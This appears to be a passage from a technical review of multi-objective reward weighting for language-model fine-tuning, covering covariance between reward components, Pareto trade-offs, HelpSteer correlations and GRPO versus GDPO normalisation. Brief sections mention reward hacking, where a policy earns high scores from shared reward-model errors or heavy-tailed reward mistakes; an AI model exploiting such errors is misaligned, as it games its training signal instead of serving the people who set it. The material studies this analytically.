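Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove a version of this for one small step of training. The step changes a component's average by the step size times the component's covariance with the total reward, plus an error of the order of the step size squared. For the whole move from the reference policy, we can scale the weights up gradually from zero to w and add up the changes:

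$$J_k(\pi_w) - J_k(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\beta} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{tw}}(r_k, R \mid x)\big]\, dt.$$

The realised gain is thus the component's average covariance with the total reward along the way, divided by β.

The same formula explains why equal changes in a weight can have very different effects. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) considers two components with weights w and 1 − w, where changing w moves the policy along the Pareto front at an uneven speed. For a single prompt, the speed is the variance of r_1 − r_2 divided by β, times a factor between 0.71 and 1 that depends only on w. If both components have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ), so shifting weight between two nearly identical components has almost no effect. The variance is 0.6 at a correlation of 0.7 and 3 at a correlation of −0.5, so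 at the same w and β the policy moves five times as fast in the second case.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on a small language model (0.5 billion parameters) that summarised Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the source. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 5.9 times the smallest. Their method, which sets the weights to even out the gaps, reduced this ratio to 2.9 on average, though the ratio varied a lot between evaluation batches.

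### Gains when the scores are jointly normal

Scores are *jointly normal* if every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Suppose that the reference policy's scores on each prompt are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ. Tilting shifts the mean of a normal distribution and leaves its variances and covariances alone, so the covariances stay constant throughout the move. The realised gains, written as a vector Δ, are then

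$$\Delta = \frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\beta}.$$

If Σ differs between prompts, its average replaces it. Statisticians use the same product, Σw, to work out a component's influence on an index.

The connection with the main effect appears when we measure each gain in units of the component's own standard deviation σ_k:

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\sigma_k} = \mathrm{corr}(r_k, R) \cdot \frac{\mathrm{sd}(R)}{\beta}.$$

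The last factor is the same for every component, so each component's squared gain is proportional to its squared correlation with the total, which is its straight-line main effect.

The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, D, equals Var(R)/(2β²), so the last factor is also √(2D). A policy optimised for component k alone, with the same divergence, would raise that component by √(2D) standard deviations, which is the maximum possible at that divergence. Joint training therefore achieves a fraction of this maximum equal to the component's correlation with the total.

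Suppose the dean's numbers describe three standardised reward components: friendliness, which is uncorrelated with the others, and correctness and completeness, which have a correlation of 0.7. With weights of 1/3 each and β = 1, friendliness gains 0.33 standard deviations, and correctness and completeness gain 0.57 each, a ratio of 1 : 1.7 : 1.7. The weights that equalised the dean's main effects, about 0.46 for friendliness and 0.27 for each of the others, also equalise the gains here, at 0.46. If both policies move equally far from the reference, the three gains sum to slightly less with the equalising weights (1.42) than with equal weights (1.47).

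Covariance shares also have a direct meaning here. The total reward rises by Var(R)/β, and component k contributes w_k Δ_k of that, so its covariance share is exactly its fraction of the rise. A negative share, which is hard to interpret for an index, means here that the component fell and made the total rise by less.

### A positive weight and a falling score

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and friendliness 0.3, both are standardised, and β = 1. If friendlier answers tend to be less correct, with a correlation of −0.5, the gains are

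$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.85, \qquad \Delta_{\text{friendly}} = -0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 = -0.20.$$

The model becomes less friendly even though friendliness has a positive weight in the reward. The weight did help, because friendliness would have fallen by 0.50 with a weight of zero. Keeping friendliness level would require a weight of 0.5, and correctness would then gain 0.75. In general, with two standardised components, the one with the smaller weight falls whenever the correlation is below minus the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger, which is −0.3 here.

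Positive correlation causes the opposite problem for a developer who reads the weights as the gains they want. Suppose the developer wants correctness to rise by 1 standard deviation and friendliness by only 0.3, and the correlation is 0.7. Even with no weight on friendliness, raising correctness by 1 standard deviation raises friendliness by 0.7. Hitting the target requires weights of 1.55 for correctness and −0.78 for friendliness, so the reward would have to penalise friendly answers. Olaleye and colleagues mention but do not pursue this reading, in which the declared weights specify each component's covariance with the total.

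The target is also inefficient, because reaching it takes a divergence of 0.66, while rewarding correctness alone raises correctness by the same amount and friendliness by more, with a divergence of only 0.50. A developer might still want the target if friendliness beyond some point does harm, but then the reward component for friendliness doesn't measure what the developer values.

### Where the policy ends up and the rate at the margin

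It may seem that correlation has overruled the declared exchange rate of 1 to 0.3. To see why it hasn't, fix the divergence D that the policy may spend, and ask which combinations of gains are possible. Among all policies with average gains Δ, the tilted policy has the smallest divergence, ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. So the attainable gains are those that satisfy

$$\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta \le 2D.$$

These points fill an ellipse when there are two components and an ellipsoid when there are more. The ellipse is a circle if the components are standardised and uncorrelated. Positive correlation stretches it in the direction where both components rise, and negative correlation stretches it in the direction where one rises and the other falls.

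All points with the same weighted sum w·Δ lie on a straight line whose slope depends only on the weights. The best attainable point is where the highest such line touches the ellipse:

$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{2D}\, \frac{\Sigma w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}.$$

At that point the ellipse and the line have the same slope. A small further rise in friendliness therefore lowers correctness by 0.3 times as much, exactly as declared. The table shows the result for D = 0.5, where either component could rise by 1 standard deviation on its own.

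| Correlation | Gain in correctness | Gain in friendliness | Correctness lost per small extra unit of friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.96 | −0.23 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.3 |

Correlation between the components changes the scores an optimised policy reaches, but not the rate at which it trades one component for another at that point. The declared weights set that rate, whether or not the scores are normally distributed. If the edge of the attainable set had a different slope at the optimum, a small move along the edge would raise the weighted total, so the point would not be the optimum.

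So reading the weights as exchange rates is correct for an optimised policy, but only for small moves around the optimum. The weights don't show how much of each component the model gained or lost on the way to the optimum, which depends on Σ. A developer who is willing to give up 0.3 units of correctness for a unit of friendliness doesn't need to change the weights, but if the developer wanted friendliness to improve 0.3 times as much as correctness, the weights are wrong in two of the three rows.

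When developers set β rather than D, as most do, correlation also affects how far the policy moves. With β = 1 and these weights, the divergence rises from about 0.40 at a correlation of −0.5 to about 0.76 at 0.7, because positively correlated components give the total a larger variance. Some of the extra gain from positive correlation therefore comes from stronger optimisation.

Animal breeders use the same algebra when they score each animal on a weighted index of traits and breed from the best. *Phenotypic and genetic analysis of energy partitioning and feed efficiency*, a study of Atlantic salmon, gives the standard formula for the resulting genetic gains. If breeders could observe genetic values directly, that formula would reduce to the expression for Δ* above, with selection intensity in place of √(2D).

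In breeding, too, a weight can mean two things, depending on how it is chosen. *Different goals, common ground*, which compares dairy breeding objectives around the world, describes two main methods. One uses economic values, meaning the expected change in profit per unit of a trait with everything else equal. The other starts from the gains the breeder wants and works back to the weights. *Evaluating the effectiveness of selection indices and their genomic prediction*, a paper on rice, adds that economic weights should reflect the market and not just preferences. As in the dean's problem, when two or more traits reinforce each other, selection can be biased against the rest, according to *Optimising desired gain indices to maximise selection response*.

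### Scores that are not normal

Many reward components are all-or-nothing, and their variance shrinks as the model improves. Suppose the only component is passing a test, and the model passes half the time. The component's variance is 0.25, so by the normal formula the pass rate should rise by 0.25 times w/β. The exact solution instead adds w/β to the log odds of passing.

| w/β | Pass rate from the normal formula | Exact pass rate |
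|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.98 |

The normal formula works for small changes, but for large ones it predicts impossible pass rates. Once a component is close to its maximum, even a very large weight can raise it only slightly further.

Lu and Jiang point out that the covariance between two reward components can also change sign during training. For example, a model might have three possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy usually writes a muddled fragment, sometimes a clear answer, and occasionally an exhaustive answer that nobody can follow.

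| Response | Reference probability | Thoroughness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear answer | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Exhaustive answer | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |

Let thoroughness have a weight of 1 and readability 0.3. The exact optimum for several values of β is as follows.

| β | Average thoroughness | Average readability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
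| 1 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.36 | −0.37 |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

At first, training mainly replaces fragments with better answers, and both scores rise. Once fragments are rare, the remaining choice is between a clear answer and an exhaustive one, and the exhaustive one has the higher total reward, 2 against 1.3. The correlation between the scores turns negative, and readability then falls below its starting level. Someone who measured the correlation on the reference policy would have predicted that the two scores would rise together.

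Very heavy tails are a more extreme case. The tilted policy exists only if exp(R/β) has a finite average under the reference policy, and this average is infinite when extreme scores are too common. A policy can then greatly raise its average reward by moving a tiny probability onto responses with extreme scores, while barely increasing the divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. Confining scores to between 0 and 1 avoids this problem.

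### Training on one weighting and being judged on another

Users may not share the developer's weights, or the developer may change them later. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) compares a model trained on weights w with an ideal system that leaves the reference policy unchanged, learns the new weights w′, and then picks the best available response for them. If the two weightings have different best responses, the trained model does strictly worse under w′ once β is small enough, because a small β puts nearly all the probability on the best response for w.

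In the example of the three responses, suppose users weight thoroughness at 1 and readability at 3. The clear answer scores 4 under these weights and the exhaustive one scores 2. The model trained with β = 0.2 averages 2.16, and its average approaches 2 as β shrinks further.

Gans's comparison favours the ideal system, which can always find the best response, whereas a real system has to sample. Ten samples from the reference policy include a clear answer about 80% of the time, compared with about 58% for ten from the trained model. Gans accepts that training the preferences into the model can be better when sampling many responses is too slow or expensive, and recommends a larger β when the weights may change.

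For jointly normal scores and a fixed divergence, a policy trained on weights w achieves a fraction of the best possible gain under weights w′ equal to the correlation between the two totals, w·r and w′·r. Suppose a developer trains with weights of 1 on correctness and 0.3 on friendliness, and users want those weights reversed. The policy achieves 90% of the possible gain if the components have a correlation of 0.7, 55% if they are uncorrelated, and 7% if the correlation is −0.5. Precise weights therefore matter least when the components are strongly positively correlated, which is also when the declared weights are the poorest guide to how much each component gains.

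### Can a weighted sum reach every trade-off?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, object that fixed weights cannot reach some of the best trade-offs. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a flat surface outwards until it last touches the set of attainable outcomes. That last contact is never at a point where the frontier of the set curves inwards.

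Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on correctness and friendliness. None beats another on both scores, so all three are on the Pareto front. But if the weights sum to 1, the third response always gets a weighted score of 0.4, while at least one of the first two gets 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the third response the best. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which a policy is no longer optimal under any weighted sum once its mining site has fewer minerals.

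The usual reply is that a policy can randomise. Tossing a coin to choose between the two extreme responses gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced response on both rewards. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the average scores of stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, and that weighted sums with positive weights find every Pareto-optimal policy. This result fails if policies must be deterministic, meaning that they always choose the same action in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that even when a developer scores the averages with a non-linear function, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic ones, provided that any improvement in the averages raises the function's value.

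Language models sample their responses, so the reply applies to them in principle. *Panacea* (2024) proves that weighted sums recover the whole front for language models, assuming the model can represent any distribution over responses, which real networks may not be able to do. Lu, Wang and colleagues stress that a network's average scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way, so training may fail to find a policy that exists in theory. A developer with two trained models could still reach average scores between theirs by sending each prompt to one of them at random.

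Where the front has a flat side, weights can select either end but not a particular mixture in between. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two is equally good, and with any other weights one action is strictly better. A KL penalty removes the problem by rounding the flat side. Jiang and colleagues show that, once the penalty counts against each component, every set of weights has a single best policy and every point on the front can be reached with some set of weights.

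But when β is small, the rounding is slight, and a small change in the weights can switch the policy almost entirely from one action to the other. Under a stronger penalty, the same change shifts the policy only slightly. Suppose the reference policy takes both actions equally often, and we put 0.45 of the weight on the first score and 0.55 on the second. The policy then chooses the action that scores (0.2, 0.8) 51% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.1 and 99.8% with β = 0.01.

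Randomising also doesn't help a developer who cares about each response, not only averages, because every user still gets an answer that fails completely on one of the two scores. Xiong and Singh consider rules that favour the worst-off component, the most extreme of which counts only the lowest score. Applied to individual responses, that rule ranks (0.4, 0.4) above both extremes, which no weighted sum can do. Applied to averages, it ranks the coin toss highest, and a suitable weighted sum can reach the same point. Xiong and Singh's algorithm optimises their rules on averages by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

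### Training that stops short of the optimum

All of these results describe the optimal policy, which training may not reach. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the training signal for a prompt vanishes when the rewards of the policy's responses, net of the KL penalty, hardly vary. If a model almost never answers a hard problem correctly, it may learn very little from that problem, even though the optimal policy would answer it correctly far more often.

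Lu and Jiang compared their covariance rule with training runs on models of about 1.5 billion parameters. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the reward combined constraint following, helpfulness and conciseness. Helpfulness had by far the smallest covariance with the total reward, which was negative on 42% of training prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while constraint following rose by 0.19. The rule identified helpfulness as the weakest component but did not predict its fall, because its average covariance was slightly positive.

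The rule did worse on two other tasks. On MATH-500, accuracy rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, although its covariance with the total reward was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. A model trained on accuracy alone finished at 0.535, so most of the loss came from also training on the other components. On news summaries, coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, although the covariance was negative on only 1.9% of prompts.

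Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the rule covering only a single update. Training a network also differs from tilting, which adjusts the probability of each response separately. An update to a network's parameters changes its responses to many prompts at once, so a habit such as brevity can spread to prompts where it reduces accuracy.

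## How correlated are the reward components used in practice?

A developer needs the covariances between the reward components to predict the effect of a set of weights, but few teams publish them. The best published figures are for HelpSteer, a family of datasets in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

### Human ratings and reward heads

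*HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced the first dataset, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) report how each attribute's ratings correlate with the helpfulness ratings. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) reports the same kind of correlation for the outputs of ArmoRM, a reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM by putting 19 linear heads on one frozen language model (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024).

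| Scores and responses | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings in HelpSteer, about 37,100 responses | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Human ratings in HelpSteer2, 21,362 responses | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| ArmoRM heads, 400 responses from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.10 | −0.16 |

Correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness in all three rows, while the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is weak and changes sign. Responses in the second dataset come from stronger and more varied models than those in the first, and at least three people rated each response instead of one. Nearly all of the second dataset's responses are coherent (the average is 3.64 out of 4), which leaves little room for coherence to explain differences in helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues think the helpfulness rating therefore depends more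 on factual accuracy.

The HelpSteer2 ratings also differ in spread, with a standard deviation of 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.76 for verbosity. In the raw ratings, helpfulness has a covariance of 1.52 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. If the covariances across responses to the same prompt had the same proportions, a small increase in the weight on helpfulness would raise correctness about 26 times as much as it would raise verbosity.

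These figures are only one column of the correlation matrix. Correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness and verbosity has one of 0.06, so the correlation between correctness and verbosity could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.39. If the scores are jointly normal and all three standardised components have equal weights, verbosity could gain anywhere from 39% to 72% as much as helpfulness.

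UltraFeedback is a larger dataset in which GPT-4, not people, rated responses on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Those ratings seem to have no published correlation matrix. The nearest substitute again comes from ArmoRM's heads, which Tsoi and Dönmez used to score 400 responses from a model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. In those scores, helpfulness correlated at 0.88 with instruction following, 0.85 with honesty and 0.81 with truthfulness.

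Wang, Xiong and colleagues write that most of ArmoRM's heads are "highly correlated with verbosity", so they subtract a verbosity term from each head. They don't give the coefficients. Helpfulness may be an exception, but the −0.16 in the table could also reflect the responses that Tsoi and Dönmez scored.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) only assumes, for its proofs, that the attribute scores taken together have a positive covariance with overall preference. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports a correlation matrix for five image-generation rewards. The aesthetic score is nearly uncorrelated with the others, with a correlation of −0.07 with a measure of fit to the prompt and 0.01 with a human-preference score.

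### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the components most likely to be negatively correlated, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on either the helpfulness half or the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and measured how often each model preferred the better response in benchmark pairs. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies. If one model is right on 95.8% of pairs and the other on 0.2%, they must rank at least 95.6% of the pairs in opposite orders.

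| Benchmark pairs | Harmlessness model correct | Helpfulness model correct | Opposite rankings, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal is better | 95.8% | 0.2% | 95.6% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest, refusal is better | 98.7% | 11.5% | 87.2% |
| Safe requests in XSTest, answering is better | 5.8% | 91.4% | 85.6% |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval, hard set) | 15.9% | 95.6% | 79.8% |

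The disagreement also appears on ordinary instructions that give no reason to refuse. But benchmark designers pick pairs of responses that contrast clearly, such as a refusal and a full answer, and two responses sampled from one policy may differ much less. The reward models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, were also tiny by current standards.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, both in reward models and in trained policies. When a single reward model learned both aims, larger models predicted both kinds of human judgement more accurately, but a refusal is still unhelpful however accurately a model scores it. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, found that strong reward models that rank high on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness. This correlation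 is across reward models, so it is little evidence of how the two scores are related across individual responses. No published work seems to report a correlation coefficient for helpfulness and harmlessness scores over a stated set of responses.

### Why the scores move together

One reason reward components are correlated is that a rater's overall impression can affect the score for every attribute. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces this *halo effect* to work by Thorndike in 1920 and describes a test for it in language models. The test describes one attribute of an item favourably or unfavourably and checks whether the model's rating of an unrelated attribute changes.

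HelpSteer2 raters who overrate a response's correctness probably tend to overrate its helpfulness too (a halo effect). Agreement between raters was 0.79 for both attributes, on a scale that behaves much like a correlation. If a rater's errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the correlation between the attributes could not exceed about 0.79 for single ratings, or about 0.92 for averages of three raters. The published correlation is 0.94, which is above both limits, though only slightly above the second.

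A high correlation between trait scores is weak evidence of halo by itself, because good work is often good in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 language models marked essays on several traits, and their raw trait scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. After a statistical adjustment for real differences between essays, the average correlation was 0.26, about the same as for human raters with a strong halo. This figure depends on the adjustment used. For the same human raters, the adjusted correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 under one version and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. To limit halo, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the language model judge one criterion at a time in its main runs.

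Reward heads that share a network can also share its mistakes, and heads that share training data may never be trained on examples where one attribute is high and another is low. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that if two features of a text always occur together in the data, no method can separate their effects. A reward model trained on hardly any correct but unhelpful answers has little basis for scoring one.

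*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) tested scoring heads that share a frozen network by having a language model damage 200 responses, one quality at a time. Making the responses less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the instruction-following score by 0.86. The score for the damaged quality always fell the most on average, so the heads do measure different things. Unclear answers may really follow instructions less well, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall in the instruction-following score came from the shared network.

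The correlations between heads in the first table are higher than the correlation between HelpSteer's human ratings for correctness and coherence, but this doesn't prove that sharing a network adds correlation. Random error in individual ratings lowers their correlation, and a head removes much of that error by predicting the average rating for a kind of response. Sharing can also produce conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova found that the neurons most active in the helpfulness and harmlessness models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% by chance. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from each model in turn into a third model trained on both aims. The two interventions moved the third model's accuracy on safety tests in opposite directions more often than in the same direction.

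Scores may also have a common cause, such as length. Tsoi and Dönmez's models trained on UltraFeedback wrote up to about 970 words per answer, and in some cases more than 95% of the answers repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition and regenerated the answers, average length roughly halved and both scores in each pair rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The same change barely moved the scores of the HelpSteer models.

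### Gated rewards

Some rewards are correlated because of how the developer defined them. Suppose correctness A is 1 or 0, and a format reward F is also 1 or 0 but can be 1 only if the answer is correct. Let p_a and p_f be the shares of responses that earn each. Every response that earns F also earns A, so the average of the product AF is p_f, and the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,F) = p_f - p_a p_f = p_f(1-p_a).$$

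Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(p_a(1 − p_a)) and √(p_f(1 − p_f)), gives the formula that Olaleye and colleagues derive:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p_f(1-p_a)}{p_a(1-p_f)}}.$$

In one of their runs on school mathematics problems, 69.1% of answers were correct at step 10 and 67.5% were both correct and properly formatted, so

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{0.675 \times 0.309}{0.691 \times 0.325}} \approx 0.96.$$

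By step 50, every correct answer was well formatted, and the rates of correct and well-formatted answers were equal. The correlation between the two rewards was therefore 1, and the format reward duplicated the correctness reward.

Gating creates correlation even between unrelated qualities. If half the answers are correct, half are well formatted, and the two qualities are independent, their correlation is 0 without the gate. Adding the gate lowers p_f to 0.25 and raises the correlation to 0.58. If 90% of answers are correct and half of those are well formatted, the correlation with the gate is 0.30, because the gate blocks few responses. This explains the low correlations of 0.19 and 0.27 found earlier for the code reward, where nearly all the programs ran but many failed a test.

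### Reward models that share errors

Developers sometimes average several reward models in the hope that their errors will cancel. In *Helping or Herding?*, cited by Olaleye and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that this reduces but does not eliminate reward hacking, in which responses that are not good get high scores. Models trained on similar data make some of the same mistakes.

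Suppose each reward model's score is the sum of true quality, an error common to all the models, and an error of its own, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between any two models is then 1.5/2, or 0.75. Averaging many models removes their individual errors but leaves the common one, so the average's correlation with true quality can't exceed 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. If each model instead had only its own error, with a variance of 1, the correlation between models would fall to 0.5, but their average would approach true quality. High correlation between reward models can therefore come from shared errors, and a policy trained on the sum of their scores is rewarded for those errors too.

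More recent work suggests that one source of shared errors is the pretrained language model from which a reward model is built. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models ranked one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The reward models appeared to inherit quirks from their pretrained models. If so, two teams that start from the same pretrained model may end up with similar errors even if they use different preference data.

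Moskovitz and colleagues found in a 2024 paper, cited by Olaleye and colleagues, that correlation between reward models also affects the point at which further gains in reward stop corresponding to better responses.

### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Most of the figures above pool responses to many prompts, while the covariances that drive an optimised policy are those within each prompt. The two are related by

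$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r_j \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[r_k \mid x]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance within a prompt. The second is the covariance between the two components' prompt averages, which is positive when prompts with a high average on one component tend to have a high average on the other. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, the first term is −1 and the second is 9, so the pooled covariance is 8.

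For reward models trained on comparisons, the second term is partly arbitrary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that adding any function of the prompt to such a reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Adding 100 points to both rewards on every easy prompt, for example, would bring their pooled correlation close to 1 without changing how either reward ranks responses to the same prompt. Heads that predict ratings on a fixed scale, such as those of ArmoRM, can't be shifted this way, but differences between prompts still affect their pooled correlations.

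With gated rewards, too, no single correlation describes every prompt. Suppose half of all correct answers are well formatted, and the model gets 10% of answers right on hard prompts and 90% on easy ones. The correlation between correctness and the gated format reward is then 0.69 on a hard prompt, 0.30 on an easy one, and 0.58 over an equal mix of the two.

The closest thing to a direct comparison combines two sources on HelpSteer's human ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues give the pooled correlations, and Tsoi and Dönmez give *conflict rates*, the share of same-prompt response pairs in which helpfulness and another attribute favour different responses. For jointly normal scores with a within-prompt correlation of ρ, the conflict rate is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. The middle column shows the rate this formula would give if the within-prompt correlation equalled the pooled one.

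| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Pooled correlation | Expected conflict rate | Observed conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 18% | 3% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 28% | 7% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 42% | 20% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 42% | 23% |

All four attributes conflict with helpfulness less often than their pooled correlations suggest. Part of the gap arises because Tsoi and Dönmez drop pairs that tie on either attribute, and close pairs are the most likely to disagree. The rest may arise because the attributes are more strongly correlated within a prompt than across prompts. The observed rates alone can't show how much each contributes. When two HelpSteer responses to the same prompt differed in both verbosity and helpfulness, people rated the wordier one as more helpful about three times in four, more often than the pooled correlation of 0.26 suggests.

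Conflict rates and pooled correlations can also give different impressions of which components compete. On ArmoRM's heads, helpfulness correlates at 0.10 with complexity and 0.85 with honesty, but the conflict rates in the corresponding datasets are nearly the same, 20% for complexity and 18% for honesty.

Few researchers have tracked correlations through training. Olaleye and colleagues kept running estimates, but only for whole batches. Lu and Jiang measured covariances within each prompt throughout training, but between each component and the total reward, not between pairs of components. Even an average of within-prompt covariances can hide prompts on which a component conflicts with the total reward, as it did for helpfulness in Lu and Jiang's instruction-following runs.

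No study seems to report both pooled and within-prompt correlations for the same scores and responses, or to track how the within-prompt correlation between two reward heads changes as a policy trains. HelpSteer2 would allow the first comparison because it contains two rated responses to every prompt. The within-prompt correlation between two attributes can be estimated by taking the difference between the two responses' ratings on each attribute, then correlating those differences across prompts. But the responses come from a mixture of models and some human writers, so the result might not hold for responses from a single policy.

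## How does normalisation during training change the weights?

A training algorithm can change the declared weights even when the reward components are uncorrelated. Most commonly used algorithms divide rewards by a standard deviation before each update. The effect on the weights depends on whether the algorithm rescales the total reward or each component separately, and on which responses it uses to measure the standard deviation.

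### Three training rules

Each training step uses a *batch*, which contains a group of responses to each of several prompts. For component k, let m_k(x) and σ_k(x) be the mean and standard deviation of its scores within the group for prompt x, and let m_k and σ_k be the same quantities over the whole batch.

GRPO adds the weighted components first, then normalises the total within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m_R(x)}{\sigma_R(x)}, \qquad R_i = \sum_k w_k r_{k,i}.$$

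Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reversed the order. Their algorithm, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each component within the group and then adds:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - m_k(x)}{\sigma_k(x)}.$$

*Batch-level normalisation* also treats each component separately, but uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - m_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

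GDPO ends by normalising these sums across the batch, so that advantages don't grow as a developer adds components. Olaleye and colleagues do the same. This step multiplies every component by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratios between them.

A component's *raw-reward weight* is the weight that a rule really puts on the component's unnormalised score. We can find it from the average update. Training changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage A, so the average update for a prompt x is E[A ∇log π(y | x)]. This expression becomes the gradient of J_k(x), the component's average score on that prompt, if we replace A with r_k, and zero if we replace A with a constant, because probabilities sum to one. The subtracted means therefore drop out, and each component's gradient is multiplied only by the number that multiplies its score in the advantage.

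| Rule | Raw-reward weight on component k |
|---|---|
| GRPO | w_k / σ_R(x) |
| GDPO | w_k / σ_k(x) |
| Batch-level normalisation | w_k / σ_k |

Olaleye and colleagues derive the last two rows by treating the standard deviations as constants and ignoring the KL penalty, so the result is approximate.

GDPO has to apply its weights after normalisation. If a developer multiplies each score by its weight first, σ_k(x) scales by the same weight, so dividing by σ_k(x) cancels it.

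### A small difference in length

Suppose a model writes four responses to a prompt. Correctness has a weight of 1 and a length score has a weight of 0.3.

| Response | Correctness | Length score | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| B | 0 | 0.63 | −0.88 | −0.98 |
| C | 1 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| D | 0 | 0.67 | −0.86 | −0.52 |

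The standard deviations are 0.577 for correctness and 0.026 for length (like Olaleye and colleagues' software, we divide by 3, not 4). GDPO's weights on the raw rewards are therefore 1/0.577, or about 1.7, for correctness and 0.3/0.026, or about 11.6, for length. This makes a point of length worth 6.7 points of correctness, instead of the declared 0.3.

GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation, 0.574, so the raw-reward weights become 1.74 and 0.52 and their ratio stays at 0.3. With batch-level normalisation, the weights depend on the other prompts in the batch. If the standard deviations over the batch were 0.5 for correctness and 0.15 for length, both raw-reward weights would be 2.

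In this group, GDPO still ranks both correct responses above both wrong ones. But if the declared weight on length were above about 0.75, it would rank D, which is wrong, above A, which is right. Under GRPO, the weight would have to be almost 17 for this to happen.

The length scores resemble those in Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, where a cap on response length kept every score awarded between 0.61 and about 0.76. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that part of GDPO's training signal may have reflected differences within this range, which are mostly noise.

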